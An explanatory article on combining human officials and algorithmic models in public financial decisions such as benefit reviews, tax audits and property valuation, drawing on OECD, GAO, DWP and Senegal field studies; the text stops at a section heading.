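# Combining human judgment and algorithms in public financial decisions

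## What a hybrid financial decision is

A public financial decision is one in which a public body, or someone acting on its behalf, gives, withholds, claims or allocates money. For example, a benefits agency starts or stops a payment, a tax authority opens an audit, or a ministry divides up next year's budget. Officials have long made these decisions with a rulebook and a file. Many now also have a model, which is a calculation that takes data about a case and returns a score, a category or a recommendation. Some models are rules written by a person, such as "check any claim where the declared rent has doubled". Others come from machine learning, in which a program fits the calculation to thousands of past cases with known outcomes. A decision is hybrid when a model and a human official both contribute to the result. "Official" here means anyone who reviews, adjusts or makes the decision,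 whatever their job title.

Hybrid decisions range from a single claim for housing support to the forecasts used to set a budget or an interest rate. The parts of a hybrid decision are easiest to see in an individual case, because it involves one person, one sum and one letter.

### Five steps, and a model at each

Before sending the letter, the office takes four steps. It selects the case, establishes the facts, decides what the law requires on those facts, and writes down its reasons. If the person objects, somebody hears the challenge as a fifth step. Models are already used in all five steps, and most of the examples come from tax agencies.

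Selection means choosing which cases get a closer look, as distinct from deciding them. Austria's central analytics unit uses models to screen millions of tax cases a year and flag the doubtful ones for review, according to *AI in Government*, an OECD survey of practice. The French tax agency also uses a model on the state's own spending, to pick which payment requests its controllers will check, according to the OECD's *AI in public financial management*.

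Algorithms can help establish the facts of a case by analyzing images. France compares aerial images with what property owners have declared and passes suspected mismatches to a human. Greece searches satellite images for undeclared swimming pools. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, is developing tools that read figures off scanned paper returns. If a tool misreads a digit, the error carries into every later step, and the official who decides the case may see only the digit and not the scanned return.

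At the deciding step, the model usually makes a recommendation and the official accepts or overrides it. An override is any departure from the recommendation. In a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identifies two exceptions, both IRS fraud tools that make a decision without human review. One decides whether to grant relief to taxpayers whose accounts carry an old identity-theft warning. The other pauses a refund when the return looks like the work of an identity thief; an employee then examines the risk factors and decides whether to release the refund. The pause is itself a financial decision because it withholds money that a household may be counting on.

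Agencies also use models to explain decisions and handle challenges to them. The IRS has a model meant to help simplify its notices, and a Brazilian programme adjusts the tone and message of standard tax letters to the recipient's profile to improve compliance. A letter designed to increase compliance may not explain well why the recipient owes money. Brazil also groups similar tax appeals by machine and offers suggested text to the officers who handle them, while the IRS analyses past appeals in the hope of improving future audits and appeals.

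The assurance that "a human decides" is therefore less informative than it sounds, because it normally refers only to the third step. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, uses a five-level scale of automation that runs from a machine that offers options to one that acts entirely alone. A single case can fall at opposite ends of that scale at different steps. For example, a human may carefully weigh the evidence in a file they received because of a score no human looked at. The British government's AI playbook of 2025, which the OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI* reproduces, asks for "meaningful human control at the right stage", but the right stage is difficult to identify.

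### An office with 100,000 claims

A hypothetical benefits office illustrates how much the choice of claims to review matters. The office pays 100,000 claims a year, of which 3,000 are overpaid and 97,000 are correct (ignoring underpayments). Its staff can review 5,000 claims a year, and we assume for now that every review reaches the right answer.

If the office drew its 5,000 reviews by lot, it would find about 150 of the overpaid claims, 3% of the reviews, and would spend the other 4,850 on people who had done nothing wrong. So the office buys a model that gives each claim a risk score. It then sets a threshold, the score above which the model flags a claim. A flag that falls on a claim in order is a false flag. An overpaid claim below the threshold is a missed case. With made-up but not outlandish performance, three possible thresholds would give these results:

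| Threshold | Flags | Overpaid claims found | False flags | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 900 | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| Middle | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| Low | 10,000 | 2,100 | 7,900 | 900 |

The staff can handle the number of flags in the middle row, and this option is ten times better than choosing claims at random. Yet seven in ten of the flags are false. That doesn't mean the model is bad, because it wrongly flags fewer than 4% of the claims that are in order. There are so many of these claims that 4% of them is more than all the overpaid claims together. When an office is looking for something rare, an official who treats a flag as evidence of guilt will usually be wrong.

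Accuracy, the share of cases the model classifies correctly, is close to useless here, though vendors like to quote it. At the middle threshold, the model wrongly flags 3,500 claims and misses 1,500 that it should have flagged, so it is right on 95% of claims. A model that flagged no claims would be right on 97%.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The low setting would catch 600 more overpaid claims than the middle one, but it would also raise 4,400 more false flags. The office doesn't have enough staff for the low setting either. Officials would have to leave half the flags unopened or spend half as much time on each.

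In the middle row, officials decide all 5,000 reviewed claims, but no one looks at the other 95,000. If the model scores seasonal workers too high because their incomes fluctuate, they will fill the review queue. Officials may then decide every file correctly while the office still investigates seasonal workers far more than other claimants. The reviews will also find more overpayments among seasonal workers simply because the office looked there more, and if the office retrains the model on those results, they will seem to confirm the original scores. To learn about the cases it misses, the office has to review some claims that the model did not flag.

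Algorithms also depend on people. IRS officials told GAO that cuts in enforcement staff mean fewer audits, and so fewer known outcomes for training or updating a model. One official said the agency might never deploy a model for ranking returns for audit, because the programme might no longer have people to do the audits.

### Interpretable, explained, contestable

People debating such systems often confuse three properties. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its whole calculation. A decision is explained if the person it affects is told why it was made; when the model is opaque, a second method has to produce that explanation afterwards. A decision is contestable if a challenge can correct the facts, reasoning or rule behind it and change the result.

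Suppose a fruit picker earns 26,000 in half a year of harvest work and nothing in the other half, when she claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. The benefits office later sends her a letter telling her to repay it. In one version of this example, the office divided her annual income by the 26 fortnights in the year, got 1,000, and compared that with the zero she had declared. This model is easy to understand, but the letter states only the sum due and nobody at the office can change it, so the decision is neither explained nor contestable.

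In another version, the debt comes from a machine-learned model too large for anyone to read. A second program estimates which inputs raised her score, and the letter lists "irregular income" and "number of employers". This is an explanation of a kind, but she can't do anything with it.

Or the office uses the same unreadable model and gives no reasons, but she can take her payslips to a tribunal, which recalculates her entitlement from scratch and cancels the debt. That decision is contestable, but it is neither explained nor interpretable. She would probably choose it over the other two, though without an explanation she would have to guess which papers to bring. With an interpretable model, an adviser could also have seen that the averaging was wrong for every seasonal worker in the country, which no single payslip shows.

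The first version is close to what happened in Australia. The Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016, compared the fortnightly income that welfare recipients had reported with an average of their annual income from tax records, and sent out debt notices without a human check. Recipients who disputed a notice had to produce old pay records themselves. According to the OECD, 470,000 notices were wrong, for a total of 775 million euros. The OECD classes Robodebt as automated decision-making that involved no AI. Its arithmetic was easy to follow, which is a reason to be wary of assuming that simple models are safe.

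### Public values, and no other office to go to

Saying that Robodebt went wrong means judging it by more than how fast it produced notices. Five public values matter for decisions of this sort. Legality means that the office pays, withholds or claims only what the law provides for, on grounds that the law recognises. Equal treatment means that like cases are handled alike, including in their chance of being investigated. Accuracy means getting the amount right, and an underpayment is as much an error as an overpayment. Proportionality means that the burden of a check or a recovery fits the sum and the strength of the suspicion. Freezing a family's whole payment over a possible error of 40 euros is disproportionate even if the error turns out to be real. Care of public money means that the office recovers what it is owed without spending more on recovery than it collects.

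These values conflict in the example of the invented office. The low threshold protects public money better because it finds 600 more real cases, but it is less proportionate because it also produces 4,400 more false flags. No threshold is neutral, so whoever sets it favors one value over the other, perhaps without noticing.

Private lenders face some of the same trade-offs, but a public office should be held to a stricter standard, mainly because the people it serves cannot go elsewhere. A borrower whom one bank turns down can try another, and a bank that turns away good borrowers loses their business. This check on banks is imperfect, because lenders often rely on the same credit records and a bad record can follow a person from bank to bank. A benefit claimant has only one office to apply to, and that office loses no business when it wrongly refuses a claim. The refusal may even appear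 as a saving in its annual accounts. The state can also collect debts in ways an ordinary creditor cannot, such as by withholding next year's tax refund. Something other than competition has to put pressure on the office, and the main candidates are reasons for decisions, review and appeal.

Safeguards take time, and a claimant who waits four months for a flawless decision still has reason to complain. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025, lists "stricter needs for privacy, transparency, and representation" among the things that slow governments down compared with firms, and its executive summary includes failure to use AI as a risk in itself. Delay is a reason to make safeguards quicker, or lighter where little is at stake, but claimants still need them because they cannot take their claims elsewhere.

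### How far governments have gone

The same OECD study gives the broadest picture of current use. It examined 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government. Of these, 57% automate, streamline or tailor a process or service, 45% support decisions or forecasting, and 30% aim at accountability or at spotting anomalies, with some cases counted in more than one category. The researchers collected the cases rather than sampling at random, so the percentages describe only this collection. Hand-written rules and established machine learning are common, while generative AI, which produces text or images, is less so. The OECD reports that many projects never get past the pilot stage.

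In public finance, the OECD describes AI as an "assistant" that takes over small routine tasks and an "advisor" that predicts events or behaviour for civil servants to weigh against their own analysis. Finance ministries have kept mostly to automation and prediction, and are wary of systems that prescribe a course of action. Models therefore mostly assist officials. Given the example of the invented office, that is little reassurance, because a model that only draws up the list of people to investigate is also assisting.

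The study places tax administration among the functions with relatively little AI, but it counts separate uses, and a narrow function like tax has fewer kinds of use. The OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), which covers 58 jurisdictions, instead counts agencies with at least one use. It reports that the share of tax administrations using AI rose from 9% in 2016 to 69% in 2023, with another 24% putting it in place. That share doesn't measure how much of an agency's work involves AI. The OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) reports that detecting fraud and evasion is the most common purpose and that risk assessment is another large one. Both purposes belong mainly to selection.

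GAO's March 2026 audit of the IRS is the closest look at a single agency. The IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from the 10 it had reported in August 2022. The increase is partly due to older uses being added late and changes in federal rules on what to include. Of the 126 uses, 84 had begun since June 2022 and the other 42 were already under way. Counting only uses still active in 2025, the number therefore roughly tripled in three years. Of the 126, 77 were still in development.

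Fifty-nine of the uses were for internal efficiency, 43 for tax compliance and fraud, and 24 for services to taxpayers. About half of the taxpayer services were chatbots and voice bots. The count gives equal weight to a tool that summarises meetings and one that ranks tax returns for audit, so the 43 compliance and fraud uses matter most here, and only 18 of them were in operation. In most of these, the model supplies a risk score or a recommendation and an official decides whether to open an audit or investigation, as in the invented office.

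Outsiders had limited information with which to check that arrangement. The IRS had marked 65 of the 126 uses as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research. Of the 61 it could have made public, 25 appeared in the inventory that its parent department, the Treasury, released in January 2026. GAO also found that the IRS's internal list omitted some tools, including several that contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases. The team that keeps the list told GAO that it had lost more than three-quarters of its staff.

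## How the work is divided between the model and the official

In most of the IRS compliance tools now in operation, a model supplies a score or a recommendation and an official decides. Working from a score is a different job from working from a recommendation. An agency can also let a model approve applications but never refuse them, let it settle routine cases and refer the rest to officials, or have officials enter facts into a formula that computes the amount. These five arrangements differ in what reaches the official, who can change the result and which errors get through.

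### A model selects and an official decides

Selection looks like the mildest use of a model, because the model works from data the agency already holds and officials can still reach any result the law allows.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing this arrangement on live claims for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age with low or no earnings. Its Targeted Case Reviews check whether claims already being paid are correct. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department disclosed in November 2026 that it was trialling a machine-learning model to help choose which claims to review. Staff still make every decision on a selected claim, and DWP keeps some of the selection criteria confidential. Dame Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, said it would consider alternatives if the model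 did not perform as expected.

A few weeks earlier, a member of parliament had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals had proved right, and how the rates differed between groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and stated that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That may be consistent with the trial, because a Targeted Case Review checks whether a claim is accurate and is not formally a fraud investigation. But claimants under review still have to satisfy an official that their claims are accurate.

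The value of a selection model depends on how much more often the claims it flags are overpaid than claims picked by lottery. In the invented office, 3% of all claims are overpaid. Suppose that 24% of the claims the model flags are overpaid, which makes it somewhat weaker than the model in the earlier table. The table below compares this model with a lottery and with a ranking that finds overpaid claims only three times as often as a lottery.

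| How the office picks 5,000 claims | Overpaid claims found | Claims in order reviewed | Overpaid claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 150 | 4,850 | 2,850 |
| Ranking three times as good as chance | 450 | 4,550 | 2,550 |
| Ranking right in 24% of flags | 1,200 | 3,800 | 1,800 |

With the same staff, the best ranking finds eight times as many overpaid claims as the lottery. It also puts 3,800 people with correct claims through a review and misses 1,800 overpaid claims. Training the officials better would not catch those 1,800, because no official opens the files.

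The example so far assumes that officials make no mistakes. If they get 5% of their reviews wrong, the office with the best ranking correctly identifies 1,140 overpayments and bills 190 people who owe nothing. The office that picks at random correctly identifies about 140 and wrongly bills about 240, so most of its debt letters go to people who owe nothing. A good ranking therefore protects claimants as well as public money, because officials review fewer correct claims and so wrongly bill fewer people.

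A hit rate is meaningful only when compared with the rate that random selection would give. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of Targeted Case Reviews identify a payment error. That is seven times the 3% error rate in the invented office, but errors are much more common in Universal Credit claims. According to *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, an article from the charity Child Poverty Action Group, the National Audit Office, which audits British government departments, noted that the early reviews found errors about as often as DWP's random samples did. DWP was already using data matching to pick cases for review, though the comparison is a little unfair to data matching because the programme began with lower-risk claims. The trial of the new model will be informative only if DWP also reviews a random group of claims.

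Officials in this arrangement have full power over the cases they receive but cannot choose them. Some may not work for the agency, since CPAG reports that DWP planned to outsource more than 40% of the reviewing staff. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the reviews, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through one and expect millions more to follow.

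The same division of labour can do much less harm when the flag leads to help. DWP also has a model that flags child maintenance cases where payments may soon break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. A false flag there probably leads to an unnecessary phone call to a parent. The department estimates that the approach keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*.

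Selection can also happen outside the agency. DWP has begun requiring banks to flag accounts that suggest a claimant has undeclared savings or has stayed abroad too long. DWP stresses in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing.

### A model recommends

A recommendation reaches the official together with the file, as with the Brazilian tool that suggests text to tax appeals officers. The official can override the model, and so has as much formal power as one who receives only a selected case. However, an official who receives a recommendation sees a proposed answer before forming a view.

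In *Towards synergistic Human-AI collaboration in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, Punzi, Setzu and colleagues describe several ways hybrid decision-making can go wrong. People may rely on a model too little or too much, and they may fix on arbitrary factors that the model has put in front of them. Relying on it too much is called automation bias, but overriding it too often can be just as damaging.

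Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 100 of them wrong. Officials override 150 of them. If 60 of the overridden recommendations were wrong, the officials have corrected 60 errors and introduced 90 new ones, raising the total from 100 to 130. When all errors are equally serious, overrides help only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. Officials are unlikely to manage that unless they have information the model lacks, such as a letter from an employer or the claimant's own account.

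Punzi and colleagues prefer a machine that sets out the plausible options, with the evidence and uncertainty for each, to one that gives a single answer. Their argument is mainly about how people reason, and they call for trials with human users to test such systems.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends varying the official's role with the level of risk. For medium and high risks, it recommends a "human in the loop", who guides or corrects outputs as they arrive. For low risks, it recommends a "human on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong. It suggests a human on the loop for financial fraud detection. That may suit a bank that briefly blocks a card, but a benefits agency can stop a household's only income because of a fraud score. Both count as fraud detection, so the amount of oversight should depend on what happens after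 the flag.

### A model may approve but never refuse

DWP's system for Universal Credit advances comes close to this third arrangement. Claimants can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first regular payment, and they repay it later. DWP made 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

The transparency record for the system, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a machine-learning model that uses data from the claim to calculate the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the model rates the request as high risk, a DWP employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. The department approves other requests automatically, unless a separate fraud control stops them.

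The employee does not see the risk score or know that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in randomly chosen requests as a control group. Because the employee cannot tell flagged requests from random ones, they cannot treat a flag as evidence of guilt. The control group also lets DWP measure the model's performance, which it reports is about three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than random selection. The middle row of the table above shows this.

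In the same record, DWP states that a human makes all payment decisions. This seems to conflict with the automatic approvals, which are decisions to pay out public money. The claim is true of refusals, which are what most people worry about.

Although the model cannot refuse a request, referring one to an official can delay it. The median legitimate request that the model refers takes one day longer than one that DWP approves automatically. That delay is modest, but the median does not reflect how long the slowest cases take, and these applicants asked for money because they cannot wait.

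The delay also falls unevenly. In a fairness assessment also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP found that the model referred some older age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, although officials found those referrals correct less often, which is fairly clear evidence of over-referral. The model also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but officials rejected the referred requests at about the same rate in both groups, which is harder to interpret. DWP committed to retraining the model. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, reports that it was assured in confidential material that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). The difference in referral rates presumably comes from other features that tend to go with nationality.

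The direct savings are small. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that over three years officials rejected about 7,000 of the requests the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. DWP has not said what the model cost to build and run. The department attributes a much larger reduction in fraud to its controls as a whole.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a similar rule for humanitarian aid, under which the system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. The program converts a questionnaire about each household into scores on seven moral criteria. It then considers up to 81 aid options for each household, which vary in amount, frequency, duration and form (cash, vouchers or food). It picks the plans that meet the most weighted need per dollar until the budget runs out. A human sets the weights, reviews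 the resulting queue and can veto anything in it.

Nowak tested the model on synthetic data. He simulated a population with preset moral preferences, generated 104 million responses from it, and checked whether the model could recover those preferences. The model passed all sixteen checks, though he notes that two are weaker than their titles suggest. He has not trained it on real data. The test is reasonable evidence that the model can recover preferences built into synthetic data, but it gives no evidence of how aid workers would treat the queue.

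The "never refuse" rule also protects people much less when they are competing for a payment than when they are entitled to one. When the budget is fixed, a place in the queue can amount to a refusal. If the money runs out after 4,000 households, the next one gets nothing, even though neither the machine nor a human rejected it. And because the program ranks plans by need met per dollar, a desperate household that is expensive to help can end up behind a better-off one that is cheap to help, as Nowak acknowledges. Universal Credit advances largely avoid this problem, because paying one claimant does not use up another claimant's money.

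### A model settles routine cases and refers the rest

Since 2017, section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code has allowed tax offices to assess tax entirely by machine, unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. The system uses the tax return and the information the office already holds. Unlike DWP's model for advances, it can decide a case against the taxpayer, for example by disallowing a deduction.

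The code also regulates how cases reach an official. Under section 88(5), the risk-management system must select some cases at random as well as those that look risky, and officials can select cases themselves. Taxpayers can also prompt a referral by using a designated field on the return to explain why an official should look at it. Referral therefore does not depend only on the model's own measure of its uncertainty, which matters because the arrangement is weakest where a model gives a wrong result with high confidence. No official sees such a case unless the random sample includes it or the taxpayer reads the assessment and objects.

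A simple rule describes when a referral is worthwhile. An office should refer a case when the expected cost of the model's error is greater than the expected cost of the official's error plus the cost of the referral:

*p*(model) × *C* > *p*(official) × *C* + *r*

Here *p* is the probability of a wrong decision on this case, *C* is the cost of an error and *r* is the cost of a referral. Suppose an error costs 500, officials are wrong in 5% of cases and a referral costs 20. Sending the case to an official costs 25 in expected errors plus 20 for the referral, or 45 in total. The model's expected error cost is also 45 when it has a 9% chance of being wrong. The office should therefore refer cases above 9% and let the model decide those below.

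The 9% threshold applies to individual cases. A model that is wrong in 4% of cases overall may be wrong in 30% of those with foreign income, and an office that looked only at the average would refer none of them. The rule also needs accurate probabilities, and models are often overconfident about the unusual cases that most need an official. Setting the cost of an error at 500 is also a choice to count wrongly refusing a claim the same as wrongly paying one.

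### Learning to defer, with too few officials

The simplest way to apply the rule is to refer the cases where the model's confidence is lowest. This can waste officials' time, because some of those cases are hard for officials too. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong on one case and the official a 28% chance. With the same costs as before, the expected cost is 150 if the model decides and 160 if the official does, including the cost of the referral. The office should leave this case with the model. On another case, the model has a 15% chance of being wrong and the official only 3%. Referring this case reduces the expected cost from 75 to 35, so it is worthwhile even though the model's confidence is higher than in the first case.

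Researchers call the problem of making this comparison "learning to defer". Related methods train a model to abstain when its confidence is low. As Punzi and colleagues explain, learning to defer also uses training data on how a human expert decides, so the system can estimate where the expert would do better.

The rule so far works only if there are enough officials to review every case worth referring. Suppose 10,000 cases pass the 9% test but officials can review only 5,000. The office should refer the 5,000 with the most to gain. If officials are wrong in 5% of cases of every kind, it can do this by raising the cut-off, say to 14%, until 5,000 cases are left. For a case at the new cut-off, the expected cost of model error is 70 and the cost of referral is 45, so referring it saves 25. One more review would therefore be worth about 25 to the office, which gives a manager a rough basis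 for deciding whether to hire.

Reviews also differ in length, so the office should rank cases by gain per hour. A one-hour review that gains 30 is a better use of scarce staff time than a three-hour review that gains 60.

Sending officials all 10,000 cases and asking them to work faster could make decisions worse. Suppose the rush raises their error rate from 5% to 12%. A referral then costs 60 in expected errors plus 20 for handling, and the break-even point rises from 9% to 16%. Many of the extra cases would be safer left to the model, and the officials would also do worse on the 5,000 cases that most needed them. Even with a sophisticated model, a rule that treats officials' accuracy as fixed will not account for this decline.

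An office also needs to know how well its officials decide, but it usually has their decisions only on the cases it chose to send them. It can learn more if it also sends them a random sample of routine cases, as German law requires, and checks the model's and the officials' answers against a more careful review. This is expensive. Punzi and colleagues list scarce data and limited applicability to real settings among the known weaknesses of learning to defer. They also object that communication usually runs one way. The model chooses which cases to send to the human, who must accept its answers on the rest.

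### An official supplies the facts and a formula computes

In the last arrangement, an official or survey worker first records facts about a household, and a formula then turns them into a score or a payment. Many poorer countries use a version of this called a proxy means test. They often lack reliable income records, so the formula estimates a household's welfare from things a visitor can observe, such as its size or roof material, and compares the result with a cut-off.

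The official can change the result only by changing a recorded fact. This helps when someone has miscounted the children, but not when a family is poor in a way the formula misses. Even if the official can see that the family is hungry, they have to record its good roof accurately or falsify the form.

Such families are common. Nowak cites a review of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, each of which missed at least 44% of the households it was meant to reach. The schemes used various methods, so formulas did not cause all of these errors. He also cites an evaluation of Togo's Novissi programme, which ranked households using mobile-phone data, without officials collecting any facts. In rural areas it missed 53% of the households it was trying to reach. A well-calibrated proxy means test would have missed about 37%, but it needed a comprehensive household register that Togo did not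 have. Facts that officials gather in person seem to improve targeting considerably, but a country has to pay to collect them before an emergency starts.

Richer countries can take many of the facts from existing records, which leaves the official with even less to do. *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making* reports that automated systems have replaced human decision makers in the main steps of determining eligibility and calculating payments for Universal Credit. The formula counts a claimant's earnings over a fixed monthly period. A claimant paid every four weeks has thirteen paydays a year, so at least one period contains two of them. Her income appears to double that month and her benefit drops, even though her employer reported her pay correctly. As with Robodebt's averaging, the fault is in the rule, so an official who checks her payslips will find no error to correct.

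## Whether officials, formulas or mixtures decide better

Two field experiments with Senegal's tax administration compared officials with formulas and reached opposite results. A formula did far better than officials at valuing property, but tax inspectors did better than a risk score at choosing which firms to audit. The property experiment also tested a mixture, in which officials recorded facts and a formula computed the value. It came second to a formula that used no input from officials.

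### Valuing property in Dakar

Property owners in Senegal owe a yearly tax on the rent that their property earns or could earn. The rate is 8.6%, with a lower rate on the first part of the value if the owner lives there. The tax administration seldom knows the rent, because most leases in the capital, Dakar, are informal and people rarely report sales. So it used to send officials to look at a building, talk to whoever lived there and estimate the rent.

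Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus Algorithms*, tested that practice during Senegal's first digital property tax census. They randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two groups of 47. In one group, officials valued each property by their own judgment, as before. In the other, officials entered 18 features they could see from the street, such as the type of fence or whether there was a balcony. An "assisted formula" then combined those features with the property's location and its built area, measured from satellite images, to produce a value that the officials did not see. The researchers also valued the same properties with a "remote formula", which left out everything the officials had entered.

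The researchers needed to know the right answers too. They hired licensed property assessors, whose daily fee is ten times what the government pays the census officials, to value 4,916 properties, and fitted both formulas to those valuations. In simplified form, the assisted formula is:

ln(value) = *a* + *b* × ln(built area) + *c* × floors + features + neighbourhood

The formula uses logarithms (ln), so a feature changes the value by a percentage instead of a fixed sum. A garage therefore adds more to the value of a villa than to that of a small house. The remote formula leaves out the "features" term.

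The researchers then compared the three methods on 2,289 assessed properties in the census neighbourhoods. The officials' valuations of annual rent differed from the assessors' by about 8.5 million CFA francs (roughly $15,000) on average. The average gap was 4.7 million for the assisted formula, 45% smaller than the officials', and 3.7 million for the remote formula, 56% smaller. Very expensive buildings push these averages up. The median property would rent for only 5.6 million a year.

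The officials mostly guessed too low, and they underestimated the value of the most expensive buildings by the largest percentage. The table shows the median tax bill as a share of the property's assessed annual rent.

| Properties | Tax code | Officials' judgment | Assisted formula | Remote formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest fifth | 4.4% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Most expensive fifth | 8.6% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |

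Under the tax code, owners of expensive property are supposed to pay a higher rate than owners of cheap property. Under the officials' valuations, they owed less than half the rate of owners of the cheapest property. The assisted formula narrowed the gap, but owners of expensive property still owed the lower rate. They owed the higher rate only under the remote formula.

Owners of similar buildings also received very different bills, depending partly on which official visited. Differences between officials explained 34% of the variation in error size when officials used their judgment, and 9% when they only entered the buildings' features.

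The evidence suggests that officials undervalue expensive buildings out of ignorance rather than because of bribes. When the researchers showed officials photographs of properties, the officials undervalued the expensive ones just as they had in the field, even though they had nothing to gain from a low answer. Knebelmann's earlier account, *Adopting an algorithm improves tax equity*, reports that officials on average gave a property from the top fifth of the market a value that belonged in the middle fifth. Sympathy also played a part. Officials valued the same photographed property 31% lower when told that its owner was retired, although retired owners in Dakar do not have cheaper property or lower incomes.

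The researchers fitted the formulas to the same assessors' valuations they used as the benchmark, which could have favored the formulas. To check this, they repeated the comparison on properties they had left out of the fitting, and the results barely changed. They also refitted the formulas to values that owners and tenants had reported in surveys, which are much rougher data. The formulas still did better, though only the difference in the median error remained statistically significant.

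### Why the mixture came second

In desk tests, the assisted formula estimated property values better than the remote formula. It explained 90% of the variation in (log) property values, compared with 86% for the remote formula, and its average error was 31%, compared with 35%. An agency choosing between them based on those figures would have chosen the assisted formula, which is the mixture.

In the field, the order reversed because the officials entered wrong features. The worst errors were in the type of wall cladding, which has six categories that take some technical knowledge to tell apart. With no features, the average error was 3.7 million francs per property. Using the assessors' record of the features in the assisted formula would have reduced it to about 2.7 million, but using the officials' features raised it to 4.7 million.

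These figures make both formulas look slightly better than they are. The assessors who recorded the features also supplied the valuations, so their descriptions and values probably match unusually closely. The remote formula also used the assessors' floor counts, because the administration had not yet processed the satellite images that would show a building's height. The main results held when the researchers left height out.

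Knebelmann and colleagues found that more training, more experience or stricter selection of the officials would not have improved the valuations much. Using the officials' valuations as an extra input to the formula would not have helped much either.

### The cheapest homes and the owners' reactions

Officials kept one advantage over the formulas, which was in valuing the cheapest fifth of homes. They put the typical home in this group at 83% of its assessed value, while both formulas put it at well over 120%. The formulas don't account for problems like a leaking roof or a dark interior that make one home worth less than its neighbour. An official who met the owner, or found tenants paying rent, could learn about some of these problems.

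Even among the cheapest homes, the formulas were closer to the assessors' values on average, so the case for officials depends on which errors matter more. A low valuation costs the treasury a small sum, while a high one means someone in a cheap home is billed for tax they do not owe. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that if the government most wants to avoid overvaluing cheap homes, it should use officials for the cheapest fifth and the remote formula for the rest. The tax office would have to identify the cheapest fifth before valuing them, but location and built area give a reasonable first guess.

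The researchers also tested owners' views of algorithmic valuation by showing them hypothetical tax bills, randomly varying the amount and the method used to set it, and asking whether they would be willing to pay. The method had no significant effect on their willingness to pay. Once owners learned that the algorithm made taxation more equal, they had a modest preference for it.

The researchers conclude that a wider rollout is unlikely to provoke a backlash. That seems too confident, because the exercise compared methods while holding the tax bill constant, and in practice the formula changes the bill. For the most expensive fifth of properties, moving from officials' judgment to the remote formula would roughly quadruple the typical tax rate. Owners who don't care how the state calculates a given bill may still care a good deal about owing four times as much, and these owners are likely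 to have the best lawyers. They could also contest the formula's valuations. In Spain, for example, the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that an individual inspection can override the administration's formula-based valuation of a property.

### Choosing which firms to audit

In the other experiment, reported in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) divided Senegal's annual tax audit programme in two. Inspectors chose half of the firms, and the researchers selected the rest using a transparent risk score that ranked each firm against similar firms. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) expected a trade-off when they registered the trial in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, because inspectors have private information about firms but could also use their freedom to discriminate.

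The inspectors' selections did better on nearly every measure. Audits that the score selected were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. They also did not reduce corruption, although the hope that they would had been one of the better reasons for using a formula.

The 47% shortfall differs from the results reported in other versions of the study. Brockmeyer (2024) reported in a summary that the two methods had detected similar amounts of evasion, and that audits selected by the score were faster and needed less staff. Bachas and colleagues reported a shortfall of 89% in a 2025 version from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, and an older copy of the World Bank abstract gives the same figure. The revised World Bank abstract gives 47%, as does the *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*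 by Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), which contains the study's code.

The 47% is the figure to use because it is the most recent and comes from the version that outsiders have checked. For a World Bank review also titled *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the code on the confidential tax data and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. This check catches miscalculations but does not test whether the researchers chose the right calculation, and none of the abstracts explains the drop from 89%. The size of the shortfall is therefore less certain than the finding, reported in every version since 2024, that fewer of the score's audits took place.

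Inspectors had to carry out the score's audits as well as their own, and they may simply have put their own first. The International Growth Centre (IGC), a network that funds research on economic growth, treats this as the main lesson and calls implementation the bottleneck. But some arithmetic suggests that this cannot explain the full 47% shortfall. If audits that never happened count as finding nothing, and completed audits found equal amounts, the 17-point gap in completion rates could produce that shortfall only if inspectors had completed just 36% of the audits they chose themselves. If they had completed 80%, the gap would explain a shortfall of only 21%. So the inspectors probably also picked more lucrative targets. An earlier version of the paper, *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), found that inspectors had chosen larger firms with similar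 rates of evasion, which would mean more hidden money per firm.

### Why the two results differ

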